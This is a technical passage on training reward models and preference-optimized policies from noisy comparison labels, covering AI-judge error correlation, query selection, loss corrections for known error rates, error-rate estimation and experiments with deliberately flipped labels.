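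Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ both err as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors, where both are wrong, from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces them to 4.2%. Using one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues measured such a fall in correlation when they paired models from different families, but shared errors on false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, they rose slightly.

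Weak judges can still be useful. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared using only the most accurate judges with using a whole panel, after calibrating each combination on pairs with known labels. The whole panel gave better probability estimates on all four benchmarks. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help if its mistakes are predictable and differ from those of the others. A plain majority vote cannot benefit from such a judge, because it counts a predictable mistake as an ordinary vote.

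### Which pairs to ask about

A label is most informative when its outcome is hard to predict. A clean label's Fisher information about the reward gap is 0.25 when people are evenly split on a pair, but only 0.01 when 99% of them agree. Random flips are another reason to query close pairs, since they destroy a larger share of the information from lopsided ones.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) tested this by training policies with a limited number of labels. Choosing pairs with a small predicted reward gap worked better than the other methods tested. However, the labels came from a simulated oracle, and the experiment did not account for some pairs being harder to label than others.

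Real classifiers tend to err on these close pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* simulates annotators whose errors become rarer as the reward gap widens. The next table compares a constant error rate of 10% with an invented but plausible pattern of this kind, assuming that the learner knows the error rates.

| Clean probability | Information, clean label | Information, 10% errors on every pair | Error rate that varies with the gap | Information at that error rate |
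|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.160 | 40% | 0.010 |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.151 | 30% | 0.037 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.107 | 15% | 0.079 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.035 | 5% | 0.054 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.005 |

When the classifier's error rate is the same for every pair, the closest pairs remain the best queries. When errors concentrate on close pairs, the best queries are moderately close ones, and a pair on which 90% of people agree is worth over five times as much as one on which people split evenly. Engineers therefore need to know how the classifier's accuracy changes with the gap between the two options before they select the closest pairs.

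Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, train partly on a mixture in which 45% of pairs have a wide gap in quality, 30% a medium one and 25% a narrow one. They compute the gaps from graded scores that an AI judge gives each answer. They calculate that for eight answers, scores are about 24 times as efficient as binary comparisons. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the judge's scores as exact and assumes the comparisons are chosen inefficiently. A good sorting method can order eight answers with at most 16 error-free comparisons, only twice the number of scores.

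A small predicted gap can mean either that the answers are about equally good or that the reward model has not yet learned to distinguish them. In the second case, the pair may still be easy for the classifier to label, which would make it an ideal query.

In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, a robot learns from a decoder that uses a person's brain signals to tell whether the person thinks an action was right. The decoder's accuracy ranged from 55% to 73% between people. If its errors were random flips, a label from the person it decoded most accurately carried 21 times as much information as one from the person it decoded least accurately.

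The robot's network estimates how much evidence it has that an action is good and how much that it is bad. Its confidence is the total evidence divided by the total plus 2. A single unit of evidence gives a confidence of 33%. Fifty units on each side give 98%, even though the action is as likely to be good as bad. The robot asks for feedback only when its confidence is low, so it stops asking about actions that have many conflicting labels.

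Wang and colleagues also keep a second store of labels that match the network's confident predictions, and train the network on it alongside the full set. This filters out many misreadings but could reinforce an early mistake, since a correct label that contradicts the network is left out. In simulations with 60% and 70% accurate labels, the complete method learned a better navigation policy than an earlier version without selective queries or the second store.

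Cleaning a finished dataset carries a related risk of treating correct labels as errors. One method in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) trains several reward models and treats a chosen percentage of pairs as mislabelled, starting with those where the preferred answer has the smallest lead in reward score. It first flags pairs where the reward models contradict the label, but with a high percentage it would also flag correctly labelled pairs whose answers score almost the same.

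### Mixing AI labels with human ones

If all errors were random flips, there would be little reason to mix two kinds of labels. By the cost formula, the whole budget should go to the labeller with the lower c/(2a − 1)². Mixing makes sense because AI labels are cheap but share biases that collecting more of them cannot remove.

Suppose engineers want to know what share of people prefers one chatbot to another, and an AI judge's labels put the estimate off by five percentage points, however many they collect. A random sample of 100 clean human labels typically misses by about the same amount, and a larger sample does better. Han and Kim saw such a limit when they took 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference and checked how many verdicts each AI judge needed to reproduce it reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair on 22 of the pairs, often fewer than the number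 of human votes required. Opus 5.5 failed on eight pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Engineers can combine human and AI labels by collecting both on some pairs, measuring the AI judge's bias there and correcting its average on the rest. If AI labels cost nothing and match the human labels with probability a, the best such combination reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction (2a − 1)². (This assumes that the labels split about evenly and that both kinds of mismatch are equally common.) The reduction is 36% when the labels match 80% of the time, and 64% when they match 90% of the time. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and co-authors that the reduction cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. Engineers can also calibrate a training loss this way, using a few clean labels.

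Developers can also use human labels to choose which AI labels to keep. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had people verify fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, and used the results to guide the automatic curation of tens of millions more. In an earlier version, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set produced almost no improvement. But training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. If the errors in the uncurated pairs had been random flips, adding 12 million pairs should have helped, unless the model had already learned most of what they contain from the initial set.

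A third use of human labels is to train the judge. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, trained a reward model on millions of human votes and reports that the model predicts people's preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than general AI judges such as GPT-5.

Sending people only the pairs on which AI judges disagree saves human effort but leaves the judges' shared errors undetected. In a study by Arena that Han and Kim describe, twelve AI judges assessed 1,460 pairs, and when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Indecision among voters explains some of the disagreement between voters and judges, but to find out how much of it is bias, engineers also need human labels for a random sample of the unanimous pairs.

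### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Comparisons have uses other than training a reward. Before learning from preferences, a language model usually learns to imitate *demonstrations*, which are example answers to prompts. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies training when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. In most of the experiments, a small language model supplied both to a larger one, for mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following.

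Imitation still worked fairly well, and the larger model became more accurate than the small model it had imitated. Further training with DPO then improved it little or not at all. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak drift penalty let the policy exploit errors in them, while a strong one kept it from unlearning the mistakes in the demonstrations.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses each comparison to decide whether to replace a demonstration:

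1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Let each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, so that it cannot simply repeat answers it has memorised.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace a demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised demonstrations, and repeat.

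Suppose half of the demonstrations and 60% of the new answers are correct, independently. Then exactly one of the two is correct on half of the prompts. If the judge picks the correct one 70% of the time, and the 15% limit does not apply, the share of correct demonstrations rises from 50% to 65%. A mistaken comparison does limited harm, because it adds only one worse answer to the dataset and the next model is trained afresh.

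This method improved the model more than DPO in all four simulated settings. Replacing demonstrations at the same rate without any comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people, who had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons, refinement again did better than DPO. The results suggested that people could still compare these answers fairly reliably under time pressure, so the evidence on very unreliable comparisons comes mainly from the simulations. They did not test training with a separate reward model, which the same labels might affect differently.

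## Correcting the training loss for known error rates

A training loss that accounts for the decoder's errors can restore the ten-minute egg answer's lead from 1.05 to the clean value of 2.20. The corrections start from the ordinary loss for one label, L(g) = −log σ(g), where g is the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's. If the classifier flipped the label, the correct loss is L(−g).

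### Fitting the flipped probability

The most direct correction adds the classifier's errors to the model. The reward predicts how often people prefer A, and the error rate ε converts this into a prediction of how often the label "A" appears. The loss becomes

−log[(1 − ε)σ(g) + εσ(−g)].

For the egg question, 74% of labels favour A. With an error rate ε of 20%, the prediction matches that share when 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74, which gives p = 90% and a gap of 2.20. Researchers call this method *forward correction*.

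Forward correction also weakens the effect of surprising labels. Suppose the reward model gives a recorded label a probability of 1%. The ordinary loss pushes the gap towards that label with a force of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under forward correction the force is 0.03, because such a label is about 25 times as likely to be a misreading as a real preference. This protects a good reward model from wrong labels, but a model that starts out confidently wrong will also learn slowly from correct ones.

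### Label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes the two possible losses:

(1 − ε)L(g) + εL(−g).

Eric Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss, but the two losses are minimized at different values. For the egg question, smoothing gives a best-fitting probability of 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 26% = 64.4% and a gap of 0.59. Smoothing has the same effect on the average loss as flipping another 20% of the labels, so it shrinks the gap further.

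Smoothing can still help against memorisation. When each pair has only one label, a large network can keep widening the reward gap in favour of every label, including the wrong ones. With ε at 20%, smoothing stops each gap at 1.39.

### Subtracting the reversed loss

The robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues has a minus sign where smoothing has a plus:

[(1 − ε)L(g) − εL(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the reward model currently scores A 1 point higher than B, so that the ordinary loss is 0.31 for the label "A" and 1.31 for the label "B". With ε at 20%, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. A person who prefers A produces the label "A" 80% of the time and "B" 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for an error-free label "A". The corrected loss works for reward models as well as for DPO.

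This loss is *unbiased*, meaning that for any reward model, its average over the random flips equals the clean loss. Forward correction is biased, which Chowdhury and colleagues consider a drawback. But it is *consistent*, meaning that with the right ε and enough labels, it recovers the true reward if the reward model can represent it. Both corrections give 2.20 for the egg question and repair Long and Servedio's example, in which flips made a linear model misorder two of four pairs.

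When the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, the unbiased loss leads to the same compromise as clean labels would, while forward correction may lead to a different one. When the model can represent the true reward, forward correction needs fewer labels. On the earlier dataset that mixes 60%, 90% and 99% pairs, forward correction needs 3.3 noisy labels per clean one at an error rate of 10%, while the unbiased loss needs 6.4.

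The unbiased loss also encourages a network to memorise the recorded labels. Its gradient with respect to the reward gap always favours the recorded label, with a size of at least ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at an error rate of 20%. If a pair has only one label, a flexible network can therefore lower the loss without limit by widening the reward gap. Preventing this requires early stopping or parameters that many pairs share.

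### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no error rate at all. A loss ℓ is *symmetric* if ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals a constant K for every gap. Its average under random flips is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εK.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, flips only rescale it and add a constant, which doesn't move its minimum. One example is the sigmoid loss, which is one minus the probability that the reward model gives to the label. At a reward gap of 1 in favor of A, the loss is 0.27 for the label "A" and 0.73 for the label "B". With 20% flips, the average loss for a preference for A is 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.2. The ordinary loss is not symmetric, because its two values add up to 1.39 at a gap of 0 and to 1.63 at a gap of 1.

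Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimising such a loss ranks the answers correctly, given enough data covering every pair. They also prove that a policy trained on a correctly ordered reward, with the usual drift penalty, does better than the policy it started from. But a symmetric loss discards the sizes of the gaps between rewards. On the egg question, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and it would do so even if only 51% of labels favoured A. A symmetric loss is therefore a poor choice when the policy has to trade a large gain on one prompt against small losses on others.

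The next table compares the losses at an error rate of 20%. A negative push narrows the gap.

| Loss | Fitted gap, egg question | Push when the label's predicted probability is 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Forward correction | 2.20 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Unbiased | 2.20 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | no limit | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

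### Correction does not restore information

With 100 clean labels for the egg question, the share for A has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 100 noisy labels, it is 4.4 points. A correction estimates the clean share by subtracting ε from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2ε, and the division raises the standard error to 7.3 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes 594 noisy labels, or 5.94 for each clean one. Fisher information gave the same ratio for this kind of pair, so the ratio applies with or without a correction. The correction only ensures that the estimate converges on the right gap as labels are added.

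### When the assumed rate is wrong

The forward and unbiased corrections both estimate the clean share as (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the observed share and ε is the assumed error rate. Suppose the true error rate is 20% but an engineer assumes 30%. An observed share of 74% then gives an estimate of 0.44/0.40 = 110%, which is impossible. No finite reward gap fits this estimate, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs.

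| Assumed error rate (true rate 20%) | Corrected share for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% | no limit |

Assuming too low an error rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while assuming too high a rate can introduce an arbitrarily large error. Pairs on which people nearly all agree are the most sensitive to the assumed rate. If 99% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are wrong, 79.4% of the labels favour A, and an assumed rate of 21% is already too high.

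A single average error rate can also be wrong for nearly every pair. The judge from the earlier example mislabels 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones, which averages to 20%. On an easy pair where 90% of people prefer A, 86% of labels favour A, and correcting by the average rate again gives an impossible 110%. On a hard pair where 60% prefer A, the same correction gives 55%, so the fitted gap is 0.20 instead of 0.41.

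### Tests of the unbiased loss

When researchers flip labels themselves, they know the error rate, and the unbiased loss does well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 pairs and flipped 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, whose averages were:

| Training method | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss | Ordinary loss, clean labels |
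|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

At that flip rate, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough for so simple a task.

Qu and colleagues compared the same losses on Llama-2-7B, for summaries and dialogue, with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. GPT-5.1 judged each policy's answers to 800 prompts against those of a policy trained with plain DPO. Policies trained with the unbiased loss won more often than they lost in all six settings, by 22 to 41 percentage points. Those trained with label smoothing lost more often than they won in all six, by 9 to 24 points, as expected of a method that shrinks the gaps further.

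The results are more mixed when the rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues also used Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips, tried four values of ε and kept the best, 10%. The unbiased loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting policy, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing. But in *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on a different dataset with no added flips, and the unbiased loss won 37.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for plain DPO. An AI judge scores that benchmark, and the win rates are adjusted for length.

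Correcting with a single error rate can also fail when errors depend on content. Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, choosing the pairs by features of their content. The small model Pythia-1B, trained with the unbiased loss, ordered only 47.7% of clean test pairs correctly, which is worse than both plain DPO (51.9%) and random guessing.

### Estimating the error rate from clean labels

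The simplest way to estimate ε is to run the classifier on queries with known answers and count its mistakes. If the true rate is 20%, an estimate from 100 clean labels has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point takes 6,400 labels. An overestimate does more damage than an underestimate, so it is safer to use a rate from the lower end of the plausible range.

A count like this gives only an average. CleanRM, the method of Pan and colleagues for pointwise labels, uses the clean labels to estimate separate rates for every answer:

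1. A small network predicts each answer's false negative rate μ and false positive rate ν.
2. The method converts each noisy label into (label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν), where "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0. With rates of 10% and 20%, "good" becomes 1.14 and "bad" becomes −0.29. For an answer that is really good, these average to exactly 1.
3. It compares the converted labels with the clean ones by *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points. A match is cheap when the two answers are similar and their labels agree. Training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total cost.
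4. A reward model trains on the noisy labels with an unbiased loss that uses these rates.

In effect, the clean labels show how the classifier errs on similar answers, so the method can fail on kinds of answers missing from the clean set.

Pan and colleagues tested it on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model predicts those labels less accurately than always guessing their average would.

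| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One rate for all answers, unbiased loss | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Separate rates, forward correction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Separate rates, unbiased loss (CleanRM) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Separate error rates account for most of the gain. The unbiased loss beat forward correction here, perhaps because the reward model could not represent the true labels exactly. The benefit carried over to policies. Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 for safety on the HarmBench benchmark when trained on the resulting reward, compared with 0.67 when trained on the reward from the ordinary loss. The best rival method without clean labels reached 0.29, 0.46 and 0.77, so clean labels may matter less than the table suggests.

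### Estimating it without clean labels

Cao and colleagues estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often the annotator disagrees with the model in training. Their method, RE-PO, alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each label is correct. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90%, the label is correct with probability

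0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97%.

If the model gives the label a probability of 10%, the probability that the label is correct is 31%. The second step trains the model on both the original and the flipped label, weighted by their probabilities of being correct, and sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability that their labels are correct. For DPO, this amounts to forward correction with an error rate learned for each annotator.

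The method is circular, because estimating annotators' accuracies well requires a good model, and training a good model requires good estimates. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true accuracies if the model's probabilities are already right and not all 50%. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. A model that shares a bias with most annotators would likewise rate the unbiased annotators as unreliable.

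Without artificially flipped labels, RE-PO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. These datasets do not identify annotators, so the method estimated a single accuracy. With separate accuracies for the 227 people who labelled the MultiPref dataset, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. Mistral-7B reached 35.5% only when training started from an assumed accuracy of 90%; starting from 99%, 75% or 55% gave about 31%. The true error rates in these datasets are unknown, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from correcting errors. In a separate test with artificially flipped labels, the estimated accuracies closely followed the true ones.

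Xu and colleagues instead estimate a flip probability for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses a logistic regression to predict it from the answers' lengths, the predictability of their wording and the gap between their rewards, then uses the prediction in the forward-corrected loss. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. If the estimated flip probability exceeds 50%, training can treat the label as reversed.

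With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, accuracy on clean test pairs rose from 51.9% with plain DPO to 70.8% with FA-DPO for Pythia-1B, and from 65.0% to 78.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. With 20% flipped, the gains were 11 and 5 points. But Xu and colleagues created the flips with the same kind of regression that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every pair whose calculated flip probability exceeded 80%. A method that learns such a rule can correct the wrong labels, so FA-DPO could recover information that random flips would have destroyed. Real classifiers' errors are probably only partly predictable from features such as length.

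### Discarding suspected errors

Other methods try to remove the wrong labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated robots that learn from comparisons between short stretches of movement. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so the filter treats a label as suspect if a partly trained reward model gives it a very low probability.

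The threshold is based on the assumption that the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The reward model then gives each wrong label a probability of at most about ρ, so its loss is at least about −ln ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the filter rejects labels with a predicted probability below about 10%. Cheng and colleagues add a tolerance that shrinks during training, because a robot that learns new movements produces pairs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They also reverse labels with a predicted probability below 0.1% and put them back into the training data.

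They compared the filter with other remedies at a flip rate of 30%, using PEBBLE, an existing method for learning from comparisons, as the base. The first two columns give the total reward per episode, and the last two give the percentage of successful attempts. Mean absolute error is the same as the sigmoid loss.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, ordinary loss | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
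| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping a set share of the worst-fitting labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Results varied widely between the five runs of each method, so the smaller differences mean little. RIME also needed more labels as errors became more common. With 500 labels, the walker scored 909 at an error rate of 10% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised the score to 741, still below 909. The equivalence ratio is four times as high at 30% as at 10%, so doubling the labels should not be expected to make up the difference.

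These tests suit a filter unusually well, because the simulated teacher always preferred the movement with the higher true reward before the flips. A surprising label was therefore nearly always an error, whereas people sometimes really disagree. Among 100 labels for the egg question, 26 favour B, of which 18 are misreadings and 8 come from people who really prefer the four-minute egg. The misread labels look identical to the real preferences for B. If a filter rejects all 26, only the 74 labels for A remain, and the fitted gap grows without limit instead of settling at 2.20.

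Filters can also reinforce the reward model's early mistakes by rejecting correct labels, especially on hard or unusual pairs. To reduce this risk, Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict how novel each situation is, so it does not start from random scores. Without this step, the walker's score with 30% of labels flipped fell from 741 to 457.

Individual label errors are hardest to spot when errors are most common. Qu and colleagues train a network to weight each pair, aiming for a policy whose preferences stay the same when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones. In that setting, the method beat plain DPO 24 percentage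 points more often than it lost to it, only slightly more than the 22-point margin for the unbiased loss, which treats every label alike.

Cheng and colleagues also tested their filter with real people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels between them to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. If those contradictions had been random flips, the 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four clean ones. More likely, many of the disagreements were on close calls, or the students judged the backflips by a different but reasonable standard.

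## What experiments with flipped labels have found

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels can test the equivalence ratio against ordinary training with an uncorrected loss. The ratio predicts that the first flips cost little and that flips near one half cost almost everything:

| Flipped labels | Clean labels' worth of 100,000 labels | Halvings of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 | 0.6 |
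| 20% | 36,000 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 16,000 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 4.6 |
| 45% | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 0 | no limit |

The last column shows how many times one would have to halve a clean dataset to lose as much information as the label errors remove. This unit is convenient because a reward model's accuracy often rises by a similar amount each time its dataset doubles.

### Accuracy on pairs

In the best-known experiments, from 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on the altered data. The reward models started from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Accuracy barely changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. At 30%, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

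Those percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because guessing also keeps a large share of the accuracy reached with the original labels. If a reward model trained on the original labels orders 70% of test pairs correctly, guessing, which gets 50% right, keeps 71% of that accuracy. Keeping 95% then means an accuracy of 67%, but keeping 79% means 55%, only slightly better than chance.

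The same study measured how accuracy changes with dataset size, which makes it possible to check the equivalence ratio. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, gained the most from extra data, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. According to the ratio, flipping 30% of labels should lower accuracy about as much as halving the dataset 2.6 times, or by 6% to 12%. The four reward models lost 6% to 15%, which is close to that prediction.

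The prediction fits Anthropic's dialogue dataset less well. Models trained on 10% to 25% of the data reached over 95% of the full accuracy, so labels equivalent to 16% of the original dataset should have reduced accuracy by roughly 5%, but the actual losses were 7% to 21%. Losses can exceed the prediction because the ratio is a minimum and lopsided pairs raise it, but the largest loss may have another cause. On both datasets, the plain 7-billion-parameter model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the two smaller models did. Larger networks can memorise more wrong labels, though this model may also have had more accuracy to lose.

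Flipping labels moved the predicted probabilities towards one half, which also made them better calibrated. On one dataset, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped, because the original reward model had been overconfident. Good calibration does not show that a reward is useful, though, since a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated when the order of the answers is random.

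### Win rates of trained policies

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on the policy itself. They trained T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to write summaries and to answer users in a dialogue. A much larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the error rate was zero before any labels were flipped. They trained the policy with DPO and counted how often its outputs scored higher than those of the model it started from.

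Below an error rate of 30%, each increase of 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at an error rate of 45%, but at 50% it made the policy worse than the starting model.

The curve steepens as the equivalence ratio predicts, since raising the error rate from 30% to 40% is equivalent to halving the number of labels twice, while raising it from zero to 10% is equivalent to only 0.6 of a halving. However, distortion of the reward alone would produce a similar curve, even with unlimited labels. Suppose the clean labels always favour answer A, and the starting model is equally likely to give A or B. With β at 0.5, the value in these experiments, DPO with unlimited labels would choose A 98.8% of the time at a 10% error rate, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Each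 step lowers the share by more than the one before, and a larger dataset would not reverse any of the decline. Because Gao and colleagues did not vary the number of labels in this test, the effect of too little information cannot be separated from that of a distorted reward in their curve.

They also tried two common defences against noisy data, a stronger drift penalty and more dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. The stronger penalty generally failed to help, and the extra dropout did significant harm. Selecting data by the model's confidence helped with some kinds of noise.

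### Why the two results seem to disagree

Shen and colleagues call their datasets "extremely noise invariant", whereas Gao and colleagues warn that performance is highly sensitive to noise. Much of the difference arises because they emphasise different noise rates. Both found moderate losses with up to about 30% of labels flipped, and the alarming figures from Gao and colleagues are for rates above 40%.

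The two studies also measured different things. Shrinking every gap doesn't change accuracy on pairs, but it weakens the effect of DPO on a policy.

Errors in the test labels also hide part of the damage. Shen and colleagues started from existing datasets, in which people had already disagreed or made mistakes. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs appears to be right on 70%, and one that is right on 80% appears to be right on 65%. A real drop of 10 percentage points is therefore measured as a drop of 5. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same reward model to provide the clean labels and to judge the results.

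Higher pair accuracy can even come with a worse policy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Llama-3.2-3B on a preference dataset. The version that gave every preference equal weight was the most accurate on test pairs, but a version trained more often on strong preferences wrote better answers. Equal weighting had improved accuracy on close calls partly by reducing it on clear-cut pairs, where a mistake does more harm.

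### Varying the quality and the number of labels

A third study from 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied both the error rate and the number of labels. It raised the error rate from 5% to 38% with the number of labels fixed at 40,000, and increased the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 with their quality held constant. The experiments covered six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and took more than 12,000 training runs.

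The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took a fixed numerical summary of each answer as input. To test a reward, the researchers sampled 500 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest learned score, and looked up its true score. Shrinking the gaps between learned scores does not affect this test, because the same answer still scores highest.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gave the best results when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, a simpler method's results worsened less. This method labels the two answers in each comparison separately, one as a winner and the other as a loser, and trains a classifier to recognise winners. The classifier also improved more consistently with more labels. How much extra labels help therefore depends on the learning method as well as the error rate.

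These results do not apply directly to a decoder with random flips, because the simulated annotators made most of their mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. Their overall error rate therefore depended on which answers they compared. Pairing answers to different prompts usually widened the gaps in reward, and the labels were more accurate and the learned rewards were better. The benefit was largest when the answers to a single prompt were very similar.

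### How training averages errors at first

The calculation behind the equivalence ratio assumes that the learner averages over wrong labels. Neural networks do this at the beginning of training, when every reward gap is still zero and each label's gradient with respect to that gap has the same size, 0.5. If 20% of labels are wrong, they cancel out another 20% that are correct, and the remaining 60% move the reward in the right direction.

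As the reward model improves, wrong labels gain influence relative to correct ones. Once the model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, a correct label pushes with a force of only 0.05 and a wrong one with 0.95. If 20% of labels are wrong, they contribute 0.19 to the average push and the correct ones contribute 0.04. If many pairs share the same features, this only reduces an exaggerated gap between the rewards. But a large network can also fit each wrong label separately, by learning some detail that identifies that pair.

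Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for the early stage, before the loss has fallen far from its initial value. In their model, each prompt is a point on a sphere with d dimensions. The points form two clusters that call for opposite answers, and a number γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. If the centres of the clusters are far enough apart, and the error rate satisfies

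ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

where N is the number of labels and C is a constant, then with high probability the trained model misorders at most a share

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

of new pairs, where c is another constant.

The second formula does not contain ε. The guaranteed accuracy therefore stays the same as errors become more common, until they reach the limit in the first formula. This fits the long flat stretch that Shen and colleagues observed. Solving the first formula for the number of labels shows that N/log N has to grow in proportion to

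((2 + γ)/γ)² / (1 − 2ε)².

The factor from the equivalence ratio appears again, multiplied by a term that grows as the clusters become harder to distinguish. Reducing γ from 1/4 to 1/8 makes this term 3.6 times as large. Training on well-separated data can therefore succeed at an error rate that would make it fail on the same number of less distinct examples.

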